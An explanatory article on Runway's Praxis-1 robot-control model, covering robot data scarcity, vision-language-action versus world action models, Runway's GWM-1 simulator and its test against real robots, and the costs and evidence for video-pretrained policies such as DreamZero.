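# Runway's move from video generation into robotics with Praxis-1

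## Robot policies, training data and the terms used here

Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for generating and editing video, announced Praxis-1, a model for controlling robots, on 30 September 2026. Anyone has been able to download it since 11 November. Developers of such models rely mostly on recordings of robots at work, which are scarce because they are slow and costly to make. Runway started from video and argues that it can make up for much of the shortage.

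### What a policy takes in and puts out

Runway's announcement, *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), opens with a short film of a robot and the instruction "Pick up the tennis ball and put it in the box." To follow the instruction, the robot's motors need numbers that specify how far to turn each joint and how wide to open the gripper, updated many times a second until the ball is in the box. Roboticists call the program that turns the instruction into these numbers a policy.

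Runway lists camera views, the robot's state and the task as the inputs to Praxis-1. The state, also called proprioception, is the robot's measurement of its own body, such as the angle of each joint and the opening of the gripper. Some policies output an angle for every joint, while others output a movement of the hand, which the arm's own controller converts into joint angles. OpenVLA, which any laboratory can download, is of the second kind and outputs seven numbers per step. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) breaks these down as three for shifting the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.

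Runway's *Policy Model*, a page about an earlier robot product, shows the control loop in a few lines of code. The robot's computer takes a picture, reads the joints and passes both to the policy. The policy returns an action chunk, a short run of future movements predicted at once. The robot carries out the chunk, the computer takes a new picture, and the loop repeats until the task ends. If the tennis ball has rolled away or the gripper has closed on air, the new picture shows this and the policy can adjust the next chunk. The policy has to learn the order of movements (reach, grasp, lift, release) in training, because no programmer has written it into the loop.

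### Why a policy for one arm fails on another

An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, grippers and cameras. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the launch partners ran the model on a legged humanoid, a six-axis industrial arm and a warehouse robot with two arms. A policy with seven outputs for one arm has no outputs for the warehouse robot's second arm or the humanoid's legs. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, call this kind of difference the embodiment gap, a term that covers any change of body, sensors or command format.

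A policy trained on one robot can fail on another even when their data share a format. *SPACE* (2026) reports a test with two common laboratory arms, the UR5 and the FR3. The researchers trained a policy to handle a cloth, using the commands that had driven the UR5, and then ran it on the FR3. The FR3 kept stopping short of where it needed to be, and no attempt succeeded. The cause seems to be that two arms can move different distances in response to the same command. When the researchers instead trained on the movements the UR5's hand had made, and added a component to fit them to the FR3, the policy succeeded in 92% of attempts.

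Camera images also differ from robot to robot. A policy works from these images, and the robot's own arm takes up a good part of most of them. *UniLatent* (2026) points out that even when two arms accept identical commands for moving the hand, they have different outlines, hide different parts of the scene and look different when they touch an object. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) also lists differences in camera position, lighting, textures and background. For instance, a policy might have learned to close the gripper when the tennis ball disappears between two black fingers. It would never receive that image on a robot with white fingers and a camera mounted higher up.

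Recordings from other robots can still help. He and Xu cite work in which pooling data from several robots improved policies built for one of them, though the gain depended heavily on the mix of data. But a company with a new robot cannot count on reusing someone else's policy and usually has to record at least some data of its own.

### Why robot data are scarce

Most of that recording happens by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer saves the camera images and every movement. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares this to puppeteering, except that a robot's joints give an exact record of their positions. For equipment, *TeleDex* (2026) lists virtual-reality controllers and "leader–follower" rigs, in which the operator moves a controller shaped like the robot's arm and the robot copies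 it. Handheld grippers can record a task without a robot, but their view usually comes from a camera at the wrist, and a human arm can make movements that the robot cannot.

Collecting robot data takes a lot of work. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording session for the dataset of the same name, one of the best known in robotics. The collector wheels a desk with a robot arm to a new spot, sets up the outside cameras, calibrates them with a checkerboard and types in the tasks that the place allows. Software then picks a task at random, and the collector performs it with a virtual-reality headset's hand controllers. From time to time the software prompts the collector to shift the desk, change the lighting or move a camera, so that the recordings vary visually. The collector typically records about 20 minutes of data at one location before moving the setup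 to the next.

Fifty people with 18 robots spent 12 months collecting 350 hours of successful demonstrations. That averages seven hours per person, though most of them presumably had other work as well. There were 76,000 of these demonstrations, each about 17 seconds long, and the collectors marked roughly 16,000 further attempts as failures. According to He and Xu, Google's RT-1, an earlier robot-learning project, gathered about 130,000 demonstrations in 17 months with 13 robots.

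Later collections are larger, mainly because they used more robots and people. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) list AgiBot World, collected with a fleet of 100 robots, at 2,976 hours. They put all publicly available robot data at around 20,000 hours, even on a generous count. They attribute the limited supply to cost, because every hour of teleoperation needs a robot, a control rig, a staged scene and a trained operator, so twice the data costs about twice as much. Collecting data with robots that move around is harder still, since the operator has to drive and handle objects at once (*Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator*, 2026). Hardware has become cheaper, though this doesn't reduce the operator's time. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes more than 3,500 hours from a two-armed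 station that costs $8,000, compared with about $20,000 for ALOHA, an older low-cost design.

There is far more online video than robot data. Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) gives YouTube's own figure of 500 hours uploaded every minute. At that rate, uploads to YouTube match the footage in DROID in 42 seconds and all the public robot data in 40 minutes. Goldberg puts the total on YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, against roughly one year for the largest robot dataset reported by mid-2025. The YouTube total, and therefore the gap, is probably much larger, since 500 hours a minute adds up to 30,000 years of video in a single year.

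An hour of YouTube video is less useful for training a robot than an hour of teleoperation, because a video of someone putting a ball in a box contains no motor commands and shows a human hand instead of a gripper. Goldberg considers it extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional motion from flat video, and judges such data unreliable for robot learning. He prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and save the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has 22 years of data from machines that sort packages. That is far more than any public collection holds, but it comes mostly from one kind of work, so the main shortage is of varied robot data.

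Runway draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, and bets that the best policies will learn from video. Its announcement describes real-world robot data as scarce and expensive, and video as "effectively limitless". The two views are closer than they sound, because Goldberg objects to using video as a source of exact movements, and a developer can take those from robot recordings and use video for everything else.

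### Pretraining, fine-tuning and weights

Developers split training into stages. In the first, pretraining, the model trains on a very large and varied body of material, which for Praxis-1 is mostly video. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a small set of examples for one robot or one task. Some researchers say "post-training", a broader term that usually includes fine-tuning. According to Ma and colleagues, pretraining needs coverage, meaning as many scenes, objects and activities as possible, while the later stage needs examples that match the robot's own body and cameras. In their experiment, they pretrained a model on 5,000 hours of recordings and then trained it on 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks.

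In the tennis ball example, the pretraining data would show many balls, boxes and hands in many kinds of rooms. The fine-tuning data would show the robot's own gripper closing on objects, filmed by its cameras, and would include the commands that made the gripper close.

Training changes a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Developers save many during training and may publish one as a base for others to fine-tune, as Dexbotic did with its robot-control checkpoint *DW05-Base*. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint. So when Runway writes that a single Praxis-1 checkpoint has adapted to several embodiments "with light fine-tuning", the natural reading is that the robots share a starting point, not that one identical file controls them all.

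A model has open weights if anyone may download the weights and run them. The term doesn't imply that the developer has published the training data, which outsiders need to repeat the training or check what went into it. The DROID team released its full dataset along with the code and the trained checkpoints. Runway's release list for Praxis-1 covers the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model, under a licence that permits commercial use. It does not include the pretraining videos.

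### Vision-language-action models and world action models

Developers now have two main starting points for a general-purpose policy, and the difference is in the pretraining.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, such as one that can answer questions about a photograph. The underlying model has learned how words relate to what is in a picture before it is trained on any robot data. OpenVLA is an example. Stulp and colleagues explain that its training reassigns output symbols that used to stand for pieces of English text, so that they stand for robot movements.

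A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. A world action model (WAM) is a policy built on a pretrained video model or world model. It predicts both the coming scene and the robot's movements, though the methods differ considerably between systems. Praxis-1 and NVIDIA's DreamZero are examples. Before it is trained on any robot data, the underlying model has learned how scenes change over time, including what happens when a hand or tool acts on something.

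In the tennis ball example, a VLA's pretraining should help most with identifying the ball and the box from the instruction. A WAM's pretraining also covers what it looks like for something to grip a ball, lift it and let it go. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* claims that a WAM learns physics and should therefore need fewer demonstrations on a new robot. The company's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* is more cautious. It treats the main arguments for WAMs as hypotheses that still lack clean, matched comparisons with VLAs, and predicts that a hybrid will eventually win. NVIDIA develops both kinds of model, so it has no obvious reason to understate the merits of either.

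The more careful article also includes a small trial that gives a fair idea of what video pretraining does and doesn't provide. Its author gave Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, a still picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a film of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. Veo had no special training for robot control. In the film, the arm moved smoothly and plausibly towards the lever and the orange in the right order. But the lever didn't go fully down, the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm changed almost at once into a different robot.

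## Runway before Praxis-1: video tools, world models and robot simulation (2018 to summer 2026)

Runway had been making video generators similar to Veo for at least two years before it offered anything to robotics firms. According to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, three founders who had met at New York University started Runway in 2018 as an "app store" for AI models. It later became known for its video tools. Fortune (2025) called it a "$3 billion AI video startup" and described its festival of short films made with AI, which grew from 300 submissions in 2023 to 6,000 in 2025 and sold out a show at Lincoln Center in New York.

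### The world-model programme and its funding

Runway co-founder Anastasis Germanidis announced a long-term research effort on "general world models" on 11 December 2023. Earlier world models each covered a narrow setting, such as a video game or driving, and Runway wanted one that could simulate the wide range of situations found in the real world. In *Introducing General World Models*, Germanidis (2023) described Gen-2, Runway's video generator at the time, as a very early and limited example. Germanidis reasoned that Gen-2 must have learned something about physics and motion to make realistic short videos, although it still struggled with complicated camera or object movements. Germanidis listed consistent maps of an environment, the ability to move around and act in it, and realistic models of human behaviour as open problems, but did not mention robots.

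They don't appear in the next two funding announcements either. In April 2025 Runway raised over $300 million, at a valuation that Verdict put at more than $3 billion. Cristóbal Valenzuela (2025), another of the founders, said in *Towards a new media ecosystem with world simulators* that the money would expand Runway Studios, the company's film and animation arm, and pay for research on generating media. He described "world simulators" as the basis for a new kind of media. Ten months later, in *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*, Valenzuela (2026) announced $315 million for a different purpose, to pretrain the next generation of world models and bring them to "new products and industries", without naming any. General Atlantic, an investment firm, led both rounds, and NVIDIA took part in both.

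Robotics was probably among the industries Valenzuela had in mind, because Runway had launched a world model for robots between the two rounds. Tomkies reported at the time that the company was talking to several robotics firms about it (*Runway announces its AI general world model GWM-1*). Germanidis has since told the French business site JDN that Runway realised very early how far video models' potential extended beyond storytelling (*Anastasis Germanidis (Runway) : "Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique"*, 2026). The 2023 post fits that account, since it presents world models as the next big advance in AI and not as a tool for filmmakers. But in April 2025 Runway was still raising money for media.

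### GWM-1

Runway announced GWM-1, its first family of general world models, on 11 December 2025, exactly two years after Germanidis's post. Runway built GWM-1 from Gen-4.5, its main video generator, by changing how the model produces video.

A typical video generator starts with random noise for the whole clip and removes it over many steps, working on all the frames together. The user can't intervene halfway, because the last frame takes shape alongside the first. GWM-1 is autoregressive, which means that it generates one frame at a time, using the frames so far and the latest input. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) lists camera movements, robot commands and audio as possible inputs. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's output as up to two minutes of video at 24 frames per second. To keep up with the user at that rate,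 the model has to generate each frame in about 42 milliseconds.

The family had three models. GWM Worlds generates places that a user can explore, GWM Avatars generates characters that hold a conversation, and GWM Robotics generates what a robot's cameras would show as the robot moves. Runway built each one by training Gen-4.5 further, and said it was working towards a single model. It did not disclose the models' size, training methods or performance. It also did not identify the robot data at launch, but later said the data included datasets from NVIDIA.

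Modelling the effects of robot commands is stricter than generating video from a text prompt. If Gen-4.5 receives a picture of a robot arm beside a tennis ball and a prompt to put the ball in the box, any plausible video in which the ball ends up in the box is a good answer. GWM Robotics receives the picture together with the robot's movements. If those movements close the gripper two centimetres to the left of the ball, the video must show the gripper missing the ball and the ball staying where it is.

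### What GWM Robotics was for

At launch, Runway offered GWM Robotics for two purposes. One was to make synthetic training data by altering the objects, instructions or surroundings in a developer's existing recordings. Runway's robotics page described this as moving existing trajectories into new environments, lighting and object layouts. Ordinary video lacks motor commands, but the new recordings can reuse those from the original session as long as the arm follows the same path. The developer gets another demonstration without another teleoperation session. The method should work best for changes such as a different tablecloth or lamp. Changing the object is riskier, since movements that gripped a tennis ball may not grip a mug.

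The other purpose was to test policies such as OpenVLA inside the world model instead of on a robot, which Runway called faster, safer and easier to reproduce. Developers could also try different movements from the same starting picture. Runway supplied these functions through a Python software kit, which could handle several camera views at once and was available on request.

Testing is a bottleneck for robot developers. 1X, which builds humanoid robots, reports that properly evaluating one policy in a variety of homes takes days to weeks, with hundreds to thousands of attempts per checkpoint. A single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, so the company can't test them all this way. A simulator would help even if developers used it only to choose the few worth trying on a robot.

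Conventional simulators handle deformable objects poorly, and someone has to build each scene. A video model needs only a picture to start from, but its results may not match what happens on a real robot.

### The test against real robots

On 27 February 2026, Runway published *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt et al., 2026), a study of whether GWM Robotics would rank eight vision-language-action policies in the same order as earlier runs on real robots.

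The real-world results came from RoboArena, a testing network that began at seven universities. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (*RoboArena*, 2025) designed it so that no evaluator can favour a policy. The evaluator arranges objects in front of the robot, makes up an instruction and requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are. The evaluator runs one after the other from starting positions that match as closely as possible, then records a preference and gives each a progress score from 0 (no progress) to 100 (task completed). Every robot has a Franka Panda arm and follows the same design as those used to collect the DROID dataset. Tasks in Runway's sample included putting a red cube in a green bowl and moving a water bottle off a chair.

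To repeat a real trial in simulation, the researchers gave GWM Robotics the trial's starting images. The policy received the same images and the instruction, and returned its movements. GWM Robotics generated video of what should follow from those movements, and the policy received the new images. This is the usual control loop, with a video model in place of the robot, the table and the cameras. Nothing in the loop checks the images against reality, so if a cube drifts when nothing has touched it, the policy has to continue with the cube in the wrong place. Such errors can build up over a long attempt, and Runway's model can run for 30 seconds.

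The team simulated 1,450 attempts, about 180 per policy, from trials in RoboArena's records. Runway does not report the number of real trials separately, but it would also be 1,450 if the team simulated each one once. About ten people rated each simulated video for progress, for a total of more than 16,000 ratings. The correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores was 0.95.

GWM Robotics correctly ranked pi05_droid as the best policy and paligemma_binning_droid as the worst. Among the other six, it swapped the order of some that had performed about equally well on real robots.

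### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

The figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close a set of points comes to a straight line. Here each policy is one point, with a real score x and a simulated score y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all eight policies. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, the result does not depend on how high the scores are. If three policies score 20, 40 and 60 on real robots and 10, 20 and 30 in simulation, the correlation is 1, even though every simulated score is half the real one.

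Runway found that policies that did better on real robots also tended to do better in the simulation. A developer with eight candidate policies could use the simulation to choose which two to try first on hardware. The result doesn't show that any of the eight succeeds often, or that a policy scoring 60 in simulation will score 60 on a robot. The researchers make the same point, and call predicting absolute success rates an active area of work. Progress scores also give partial credit, so an average of 50 doesn't necessarily mean that the robot finished half of its tasks.

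The correlation is also uncertain because it rests on only eight policies. The 16,000 ratings make each policy's simulated score more precise, but they do not add points to the correlation, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.99. One very good policy and one very bad one, which are easy to tell apart, can also account for much of a high correlation. A developer choosing between checkpoints from the same training run would usually face smaller differences, closer to those among the six policies in the middle.

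Runway also reports a ranking measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest real score gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all the policies. Zero means a perfect ranking. Runway's model scored 0.033, or about three percentage points on a scale from 0 to 1. Runway calls this a negligible worst-case error between any two policies, which is not quite right, because the measure is an average. With eight policies, a single mistaken pair as much as 13 points apart could produce an average of 0.033. Since Runway describes the swapped policies as performing similarly, the true gap was probably smaller.

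According to the study, GWM Robotics outperforms PolaRiS, a recent simulator that reconstructs real scenes in 3D. On the policy designs tested with both, Runway's model had a correlation of 0.986 against 0.98 for PolaRiS, and both ranked the designs correctly, so they are practically tied. The stronger argument for Runway's model is that it takes less labour, because PolaRiS needs someone to scan each scene and set up the objects by hand.

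### How other video simulators compare

Google DeepMind had run a similar test two months earlier with a version of Veo that it had trained further on robot data. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) covers eight versions of one policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials across all its experiments. People marked each eight-second simulated attempt as a success or a failure. Veo also ranked the policies well, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones, but the predictions were too low for every policy.

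Other video models make the opposite mistake. 1X found that its world model predicted success too often when the training data contained no failures. In the generated video, objects shifted to where the robot could pick them up more easily, or the gripper succeeded from too far away. Deliberate failures by a human operator didn't help much because they looked different from policies' own mistakes, so 1X had to record its policies failing on their own. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes the same problem as video models "self-correcting" a policy's failures, and warns that it can persist even with more failures in the training data. A generator trained mostly on videos of people succeeding might well have this problem.

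1X's world model predicts whether the robot will succeed as well as what the cameras will show. 1X also measured how often the model correctly predicts the outcome of a single attempt, which Runway did not report. On one task, moving objects between shelves, it was right 63% of the time, rising to 71% when 1X added data from a different task. Guessing would give 50%. 1X calculates that even a model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two checkpoints 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points.

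A simulator can rank policies well while being unreliable about any one attempt and about how good the policies are. If the model is wrong about 30% of successes and 30% of failures, a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 62% of the time, and one that really succeeds 65% of the time will appear to succeed 56% of the time. The better policy still ranks higher, and a few hundred attempts will usually be enough to show the difference. But both rates are too low, and the gap between them has shrunk from 15 points to six.

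Runway's evidence is also limited to one kind of arm working mostly at a table. The researchers trained GWM Robotics on several embodiments, but left the others for later tests. 1X had trouble when its humanoid walked, because small errors in the position of the legs added up with every step. 1X also had trouble with unfamiliar objects. After too little training on air fryers, its model generated a robot pulling the whole appliance off the counter instead of just the tray out.

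### From simulating robots to controlling them

Runway applied the same approach to other products over the summer of 2026. Solaris, announced on 31 August, generates the screen of an app or website frame by frame as someone uses it, without any underlying interface code. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) describes it as another adaptation of Gen-4.5 and suggests it for training AI agents as well as for human users. GWM Worlds 2 followed on 3 September, adding sound and letting users direct any character, or the scene itself, by typing what should happen.

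Runway lists robotics among the uses for GWM Worlds 2, but the only robot test in its *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) is very simple. An AI agent steered a humanoid robot through a generated world with a red flag on the left and a blue flag on the right. It reached whichever flag the researchers named on the first try, then reached both in sequence. The agent could only choose between forward, backward, left and right, so it never had to control a joint or a gripper.

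In the JDN interview, published that August, Germanidis said that storytelling was still the core of Runway's business and that its newer work focused mainly on robotics and games. Asked whether Runway was trying to do too much, he conceded that this was "undeniably a risk." He said the company was trying to take things in the right order and that life sciences, for example, would have to wait.

Before Praxis-1, Runway's main role in robotics was to simulate robots for other companies. A customer's policy produced the movements, and GWM Robotics generated a video of their predicted results. But Runway's robotics page already offered the Policy Model, a version of GWM-1 that Runway fine-tuned for each customer's robot and tasks as a custom service. Customers could also license GWM-1 as a basis for their own policies. The GWM-1 announcement now also mentions "policy execution", but Runway has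 edited that page since the launch, and *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* mentions only synthetic data and testing. Runway now calls Praxis-1 its first robotics release.

On 8 September 2026, Runway announced that the team from Kinetix, a Paris laboratory that works on 3D human motion, was joining it to help with robotics. In Runway's announcement (2026), Germanidis said the company had spent years teaching models to simulate the world and that the next step was "teaching them how to take actions in the world". Runway announced Praxis-1 three weeks later.

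## How video models became robot controllers (2023 to September 2026)

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers developed two main ways to get motor commands from a video model, and Praxis-1 builds on this work. In the older design, a video model generates a video of the task and a second model works out the movements that would produce it. In the newer design, a single network generates the video and the movements together.

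### Generating the video first

UniPi (2023) was an early example of the two-step design. According to NVIDIA, it generated a series of future images from the current camera image and an instruction, and a separate inverse dynamics model then recovered the movements. An inverse dynamics model takes two images and estimates the action that led from one to the other. If the gripper is open around the ball in the first image and closed on it in the second, the model outputs a command to close the gripper.

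That is usually easier than what an ordinary policy does. A policy has to choose among many reasonable ways to reach for a ball, while an inverse dynamics model only has to identify the movement that connects two pictures. An inverse dynamics model also needs no instruction, so developers can train it on recordings of a robot moving aimlessly.

The idea took several years to catch on, mainly because training a video model required so much computing. UniPi had to pretrain its video generator from scratch, which NVIDIA roughly estimates took 1.67 × 10²³ calculations, far more than most robotics laboratories could run. Later projects could start from open video models such as Wan and NVIDIA's Cosmos, and only had to adapt them.

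1X, which also uses a world model to test policies, is one of them. Its *From Video to Action* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter video model that controls 1X's humanoid, NEO. 1X trained the video model further on 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of robot recordings. It trained the inverse dynamics model on another 400 hours of robot data, including random movements.

The system takes 11 seconds on several GPUs to generate five seconds of video, and another second to extract the movements. NEO then carries out the whole plan, so if the tennis ball rolls away after the first second, the robot will probably still reach for the old spot. 1X also found that NEO's hand could stop short or go too far even when the generated video showed the task succeeding, which it attributes to the model representing depth poorly. Goldberg's doubts about recovering precise motion from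 flat video seem justified here.

When the video was visibly wrong, the robot almost never succeeded. For the task of pulling a tissue from a box, the model sometimes generated a video of NEO picking up the box instead. 1X raised the success rate on this task from 30% to 45% by generating eight videos and having the robot carry out the best one.

*Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works without an inverse dynamics model. Its 14-billion-parameter video model usually generates a video of a human hand doing the task. Other software reconstructs the hand's 3D position in each frame and converts it into movements for a robot hand or gripper. The robot hand swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts, but opened a box in only two of ten. With a simple gripper, the system picked up objects in five of ten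 attempts, compared with three for the VLA π0 and none for OpenVLA. Neither VLA had extra training for the test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do after fine-tuning. Generating a single plan took several minutes on one GPU, and the robot carried it out without checking the cameras again.

A robot may not need a fully generated video. *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) connects a smaller network, the action decoder, to the inside of a video model. The decoder reads the video model's internal signals while the future frames are still partly noise, and converts them into movements. On one set of simulated tasks, the best average result came from a single pass through the video model, when the future frames were pure noise. The researchers suspect that a fully generated video contains errors that mislead the decoder.

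When the decoder received recordings of what really happened next instead of the model's predictions, the policy succeeded almost every time. In these simulated tasks, then, the policy was limited mostly by how well the video model predicted the future, rather than by how well the decoder converted video into movements.

### Generating video and movements together

NVIDIA traces the joint design to GR-1, a small 2023 network that learned to predict future images and robot movements together. DreamZero applies the idea on a much larger scale. Ye, Ge and colleagues (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) built it by adding small components to Wan 2.1, an open video model with 14 billion parameters. These components translate the robot's state and movements into the network's internal format and back.

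The joint prediction is equivalent to the two steps above. In terms of probabilities,

p(video, movements | past images, instruction, state) = p(video | past images, instruction, state) × p(movements | all images, state)

where "all images" means the past ones and the predicted ones. The first factor on the right is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics. The instruction is missing from the second factor, on the assumption that it adds nothing once the video is known. If the film shows the gripper closing on the ball, the command is the same whatever the user asked for. DreamZero learns both factors in one network, which Ye and colleagues expect to keep the video and the movements better aligned than two separate models would.

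The network is a diffusion transformer, which removes noise step by step, as most video generators do. To train it, the researchers cut each recording into chunks of 1.6 seconds. Chunk k consists of compressed video frames zₖ and movements aₖ. They mix both with random noise εₖ:

xₖ = tₖ·[zₖ, aₖ] + (1 − tₖ)·εₖ

The number tₖ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of noise. At 0 the mixture xₖ is pure noise, and at 1 it is the clean recording. The difference between the two ends is called the velocity:

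vₖ = [zₖ, aₖ] − εₖ

The network sees the noisy mixture and has to estimate the velocity. Training reduces the average error, which the paper gives (in slightly different notation) as

L(θ) = E[ (1/K) Σₖ w(tₖ) · ‖u_θ(xₖ; Cₖ, c, qₖ, tₖ) − vₖ‖² ]

Here u_θ is the network, with weights θ. It receives the noisy mixture xₖ, the clean video and movements of all earlier chunks (Cₖ), the instruction (c), the robot's state at that point (qₖ) and the noise setting (tₖ). The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over every number in the chunk. K is the number of chunks, w(tₖ) is a positive weight that lets the developers emphasise some noise levels over others, and E is the average over recordings, noise and noise settings. Many image and video generators also use this method, called flow matching.

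For example, suppose the recorded movement of one joint is 0.8 on a normalised scale, and the random noise is −0.4. The velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the network should output 1.2. The trained policy runs without a recording, so it starts from the noise, −0.4. The network estimates the velocity, and the computer adds a quarter of it, giving −0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.1. If the network's estimates are right, three more such steps lead to 0.8. The same steps turn the noisy video frames into a picture of the near future.

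Ye and colleagues retrained all the main layers of the video model. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, but it gave worse results. In mimic-video, LoRA was good enough for adapting the video model to recordings of robots, but a separate decoder handled the movements.

### One control cycle

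In each cycle of DreamZero on a two-armed AgiBot robot, software joins the camera views into one picture, compresses it and passes it to the network along with the instruction and the robot's state. The network also has access to several seconds of earlier images. Starting from noise, it generates 1.6 seconds of video and an action chunk of 48 movements. A filter smooths the movements, and the arms carry them out at 30 per second.

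The network predicts the next chunk from newer images while the arms are still moving, and it can finish about seven predictions a second. At that rate, the arms complete only four or five of the 48 movements in a chunk before a newer one is ready, so the robot can react to a change within a fraction of a second.

After each chunk, the software replaces the generated video with the real camera images. This avoids the build-up of errors that can affect Runway's policy simulator. DreamZero's video only has to be right for a second or two, but Ye and colleagues report that most failures began when the video showed the wrong movement and the arms followed it.

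### What a prediction costs

Generating video takes a lot of computation for a program that has to control a moving arm. The first version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds on one GPU to predict 1.6 seconds of motion. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds by making a series of changes and using much more powerful hardware, two NVIDIA GB200 chips.

DreamZero saved time on guidance, a standard technique in image and video generation that runs the network twice at every step, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference so that the result follows the instruction more closely. DreamZero ran the two passes at the same time on separate GPUs. It also cut the number of noise-removal steps from 16 to four by reusing earlier results when they had hardly changed. Going from four steps to one reduced average progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 52%, because the movements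 had to come from video that was still mostly noise. Training the model for this situation raised average progress to 74%.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) gives comparable figures for several models on a B200, a data-centre GPU. It reports them as real-time factors, meaning the computing time needed for each second of robot motion. FLUX 3 Action, the company's own WAM, predicts 2.13 seconds of motion at a factor of 0.048, so one prediction takes 2.13 × 0.048 ≈ 0.10 seconds.

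NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano has a factor of 0.150. According to *Cosmos 3* (2026), its robot version predicts 32 movements at 15 per second, which is also 2.13 seconds of motion, so each prediction takes about 0.32 seconds. π0.5 is a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and a version of it came first in Runway's simulator test. It has a factor of 0.032 and predicts one second of motion at a time, so each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds.

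The real-time factor assumes that the robot carries out every movement it predicts. A robot that replaces its plan early, as DreamZero does, also computes movements it never makes. The last column of the table shows the computation needed when a robot makes a new prediction every half second.

| Model | Parameters | Motion per prediction | Real-time factor | Time per prediction | Computing time per second, with a new prediction every 0.5 s |
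|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16 billion | 2.13 s | 0.150 | 0.32 s | 0.64 s |
| FLUX 3 Action | 7 billion | 2.13 s | 0.048 | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |
| FLUX 3 Action, fastest version | 7 billion | 2.13 s | 0.015 | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 1.0 s | 0.032 | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |

The standard FLUX 3 Action has one and a half times the real-time factor of π0.5. For a robot that makes a new prediction every half second, it needs about three times as much computing time. The fastest version has less than half the real-time factor of π0.5, but the two need the same computing time when both robots update equally often. Black Forest Labs made this version by training the model to do in one step what had taken several, which lowered its success rate on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, by about four percentage points.

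These are the company's own measurements, and the comparison slightly favors its model because the WAMs ran with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, while π0.5 ran only with 16-bit numbers. Still, the figures show that a WAM no longer has to be slower than a VLA if the developer accepts some loss of performance. But few robots carry a B200. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 that runs on a computer small enough to fit in the robot.

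### Evidence that video pretraining helps

All this computing is worthwhile only if a video model is a better starting point than a model pretrained on images and text. The fairest test so far is probably in mimic-video, which attached the same kind of action decoder to a video model with 2 billion parameters and to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion, and used the same robot data for both. On SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark, the video version succeeded in 46.9% of attempts and the PaliGemma version in 35.4%. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, they scored 93.9% and 85.9%.

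The two versions differed most in how much robot data they needed. On LIBERO, the video version matched the vision-language version's best result with a tenth of the demonstrations. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time.

The researchers modeled the vision-language version on π0.5 but did not train it on the large amount of robot data that Physical Intelligence used for the original. This makes the comparison a fairer test of pretraining but less useful for choosing a finished policy. An improved version of OpenVLA, which was trained on such data, scored 96.9% on LIBERO, higher than mimic-video.

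DreamZero outperformed VLAs that had been pretrained on robot data. Ye and colleagues trained all the policies on the same 500 hours of AgiBot recordings and tested them on ten tasks that were not in the data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. DreamZero's average progress was 39.5%, compared with 16.3% for the best VLA, which had started from a checkpoint trained on thousands of hours of robot data. VLAs without such pretraining averaged less than 1%. In a second test, on a single arm, the policies tried 20 unfamiliar tasks twice each. DreamZero's average progress was 49%, but it completed only nine of the 40 attempts. GR00T N1.6, NVIDIA's own VLA, completed five, and π0.5 completed three.

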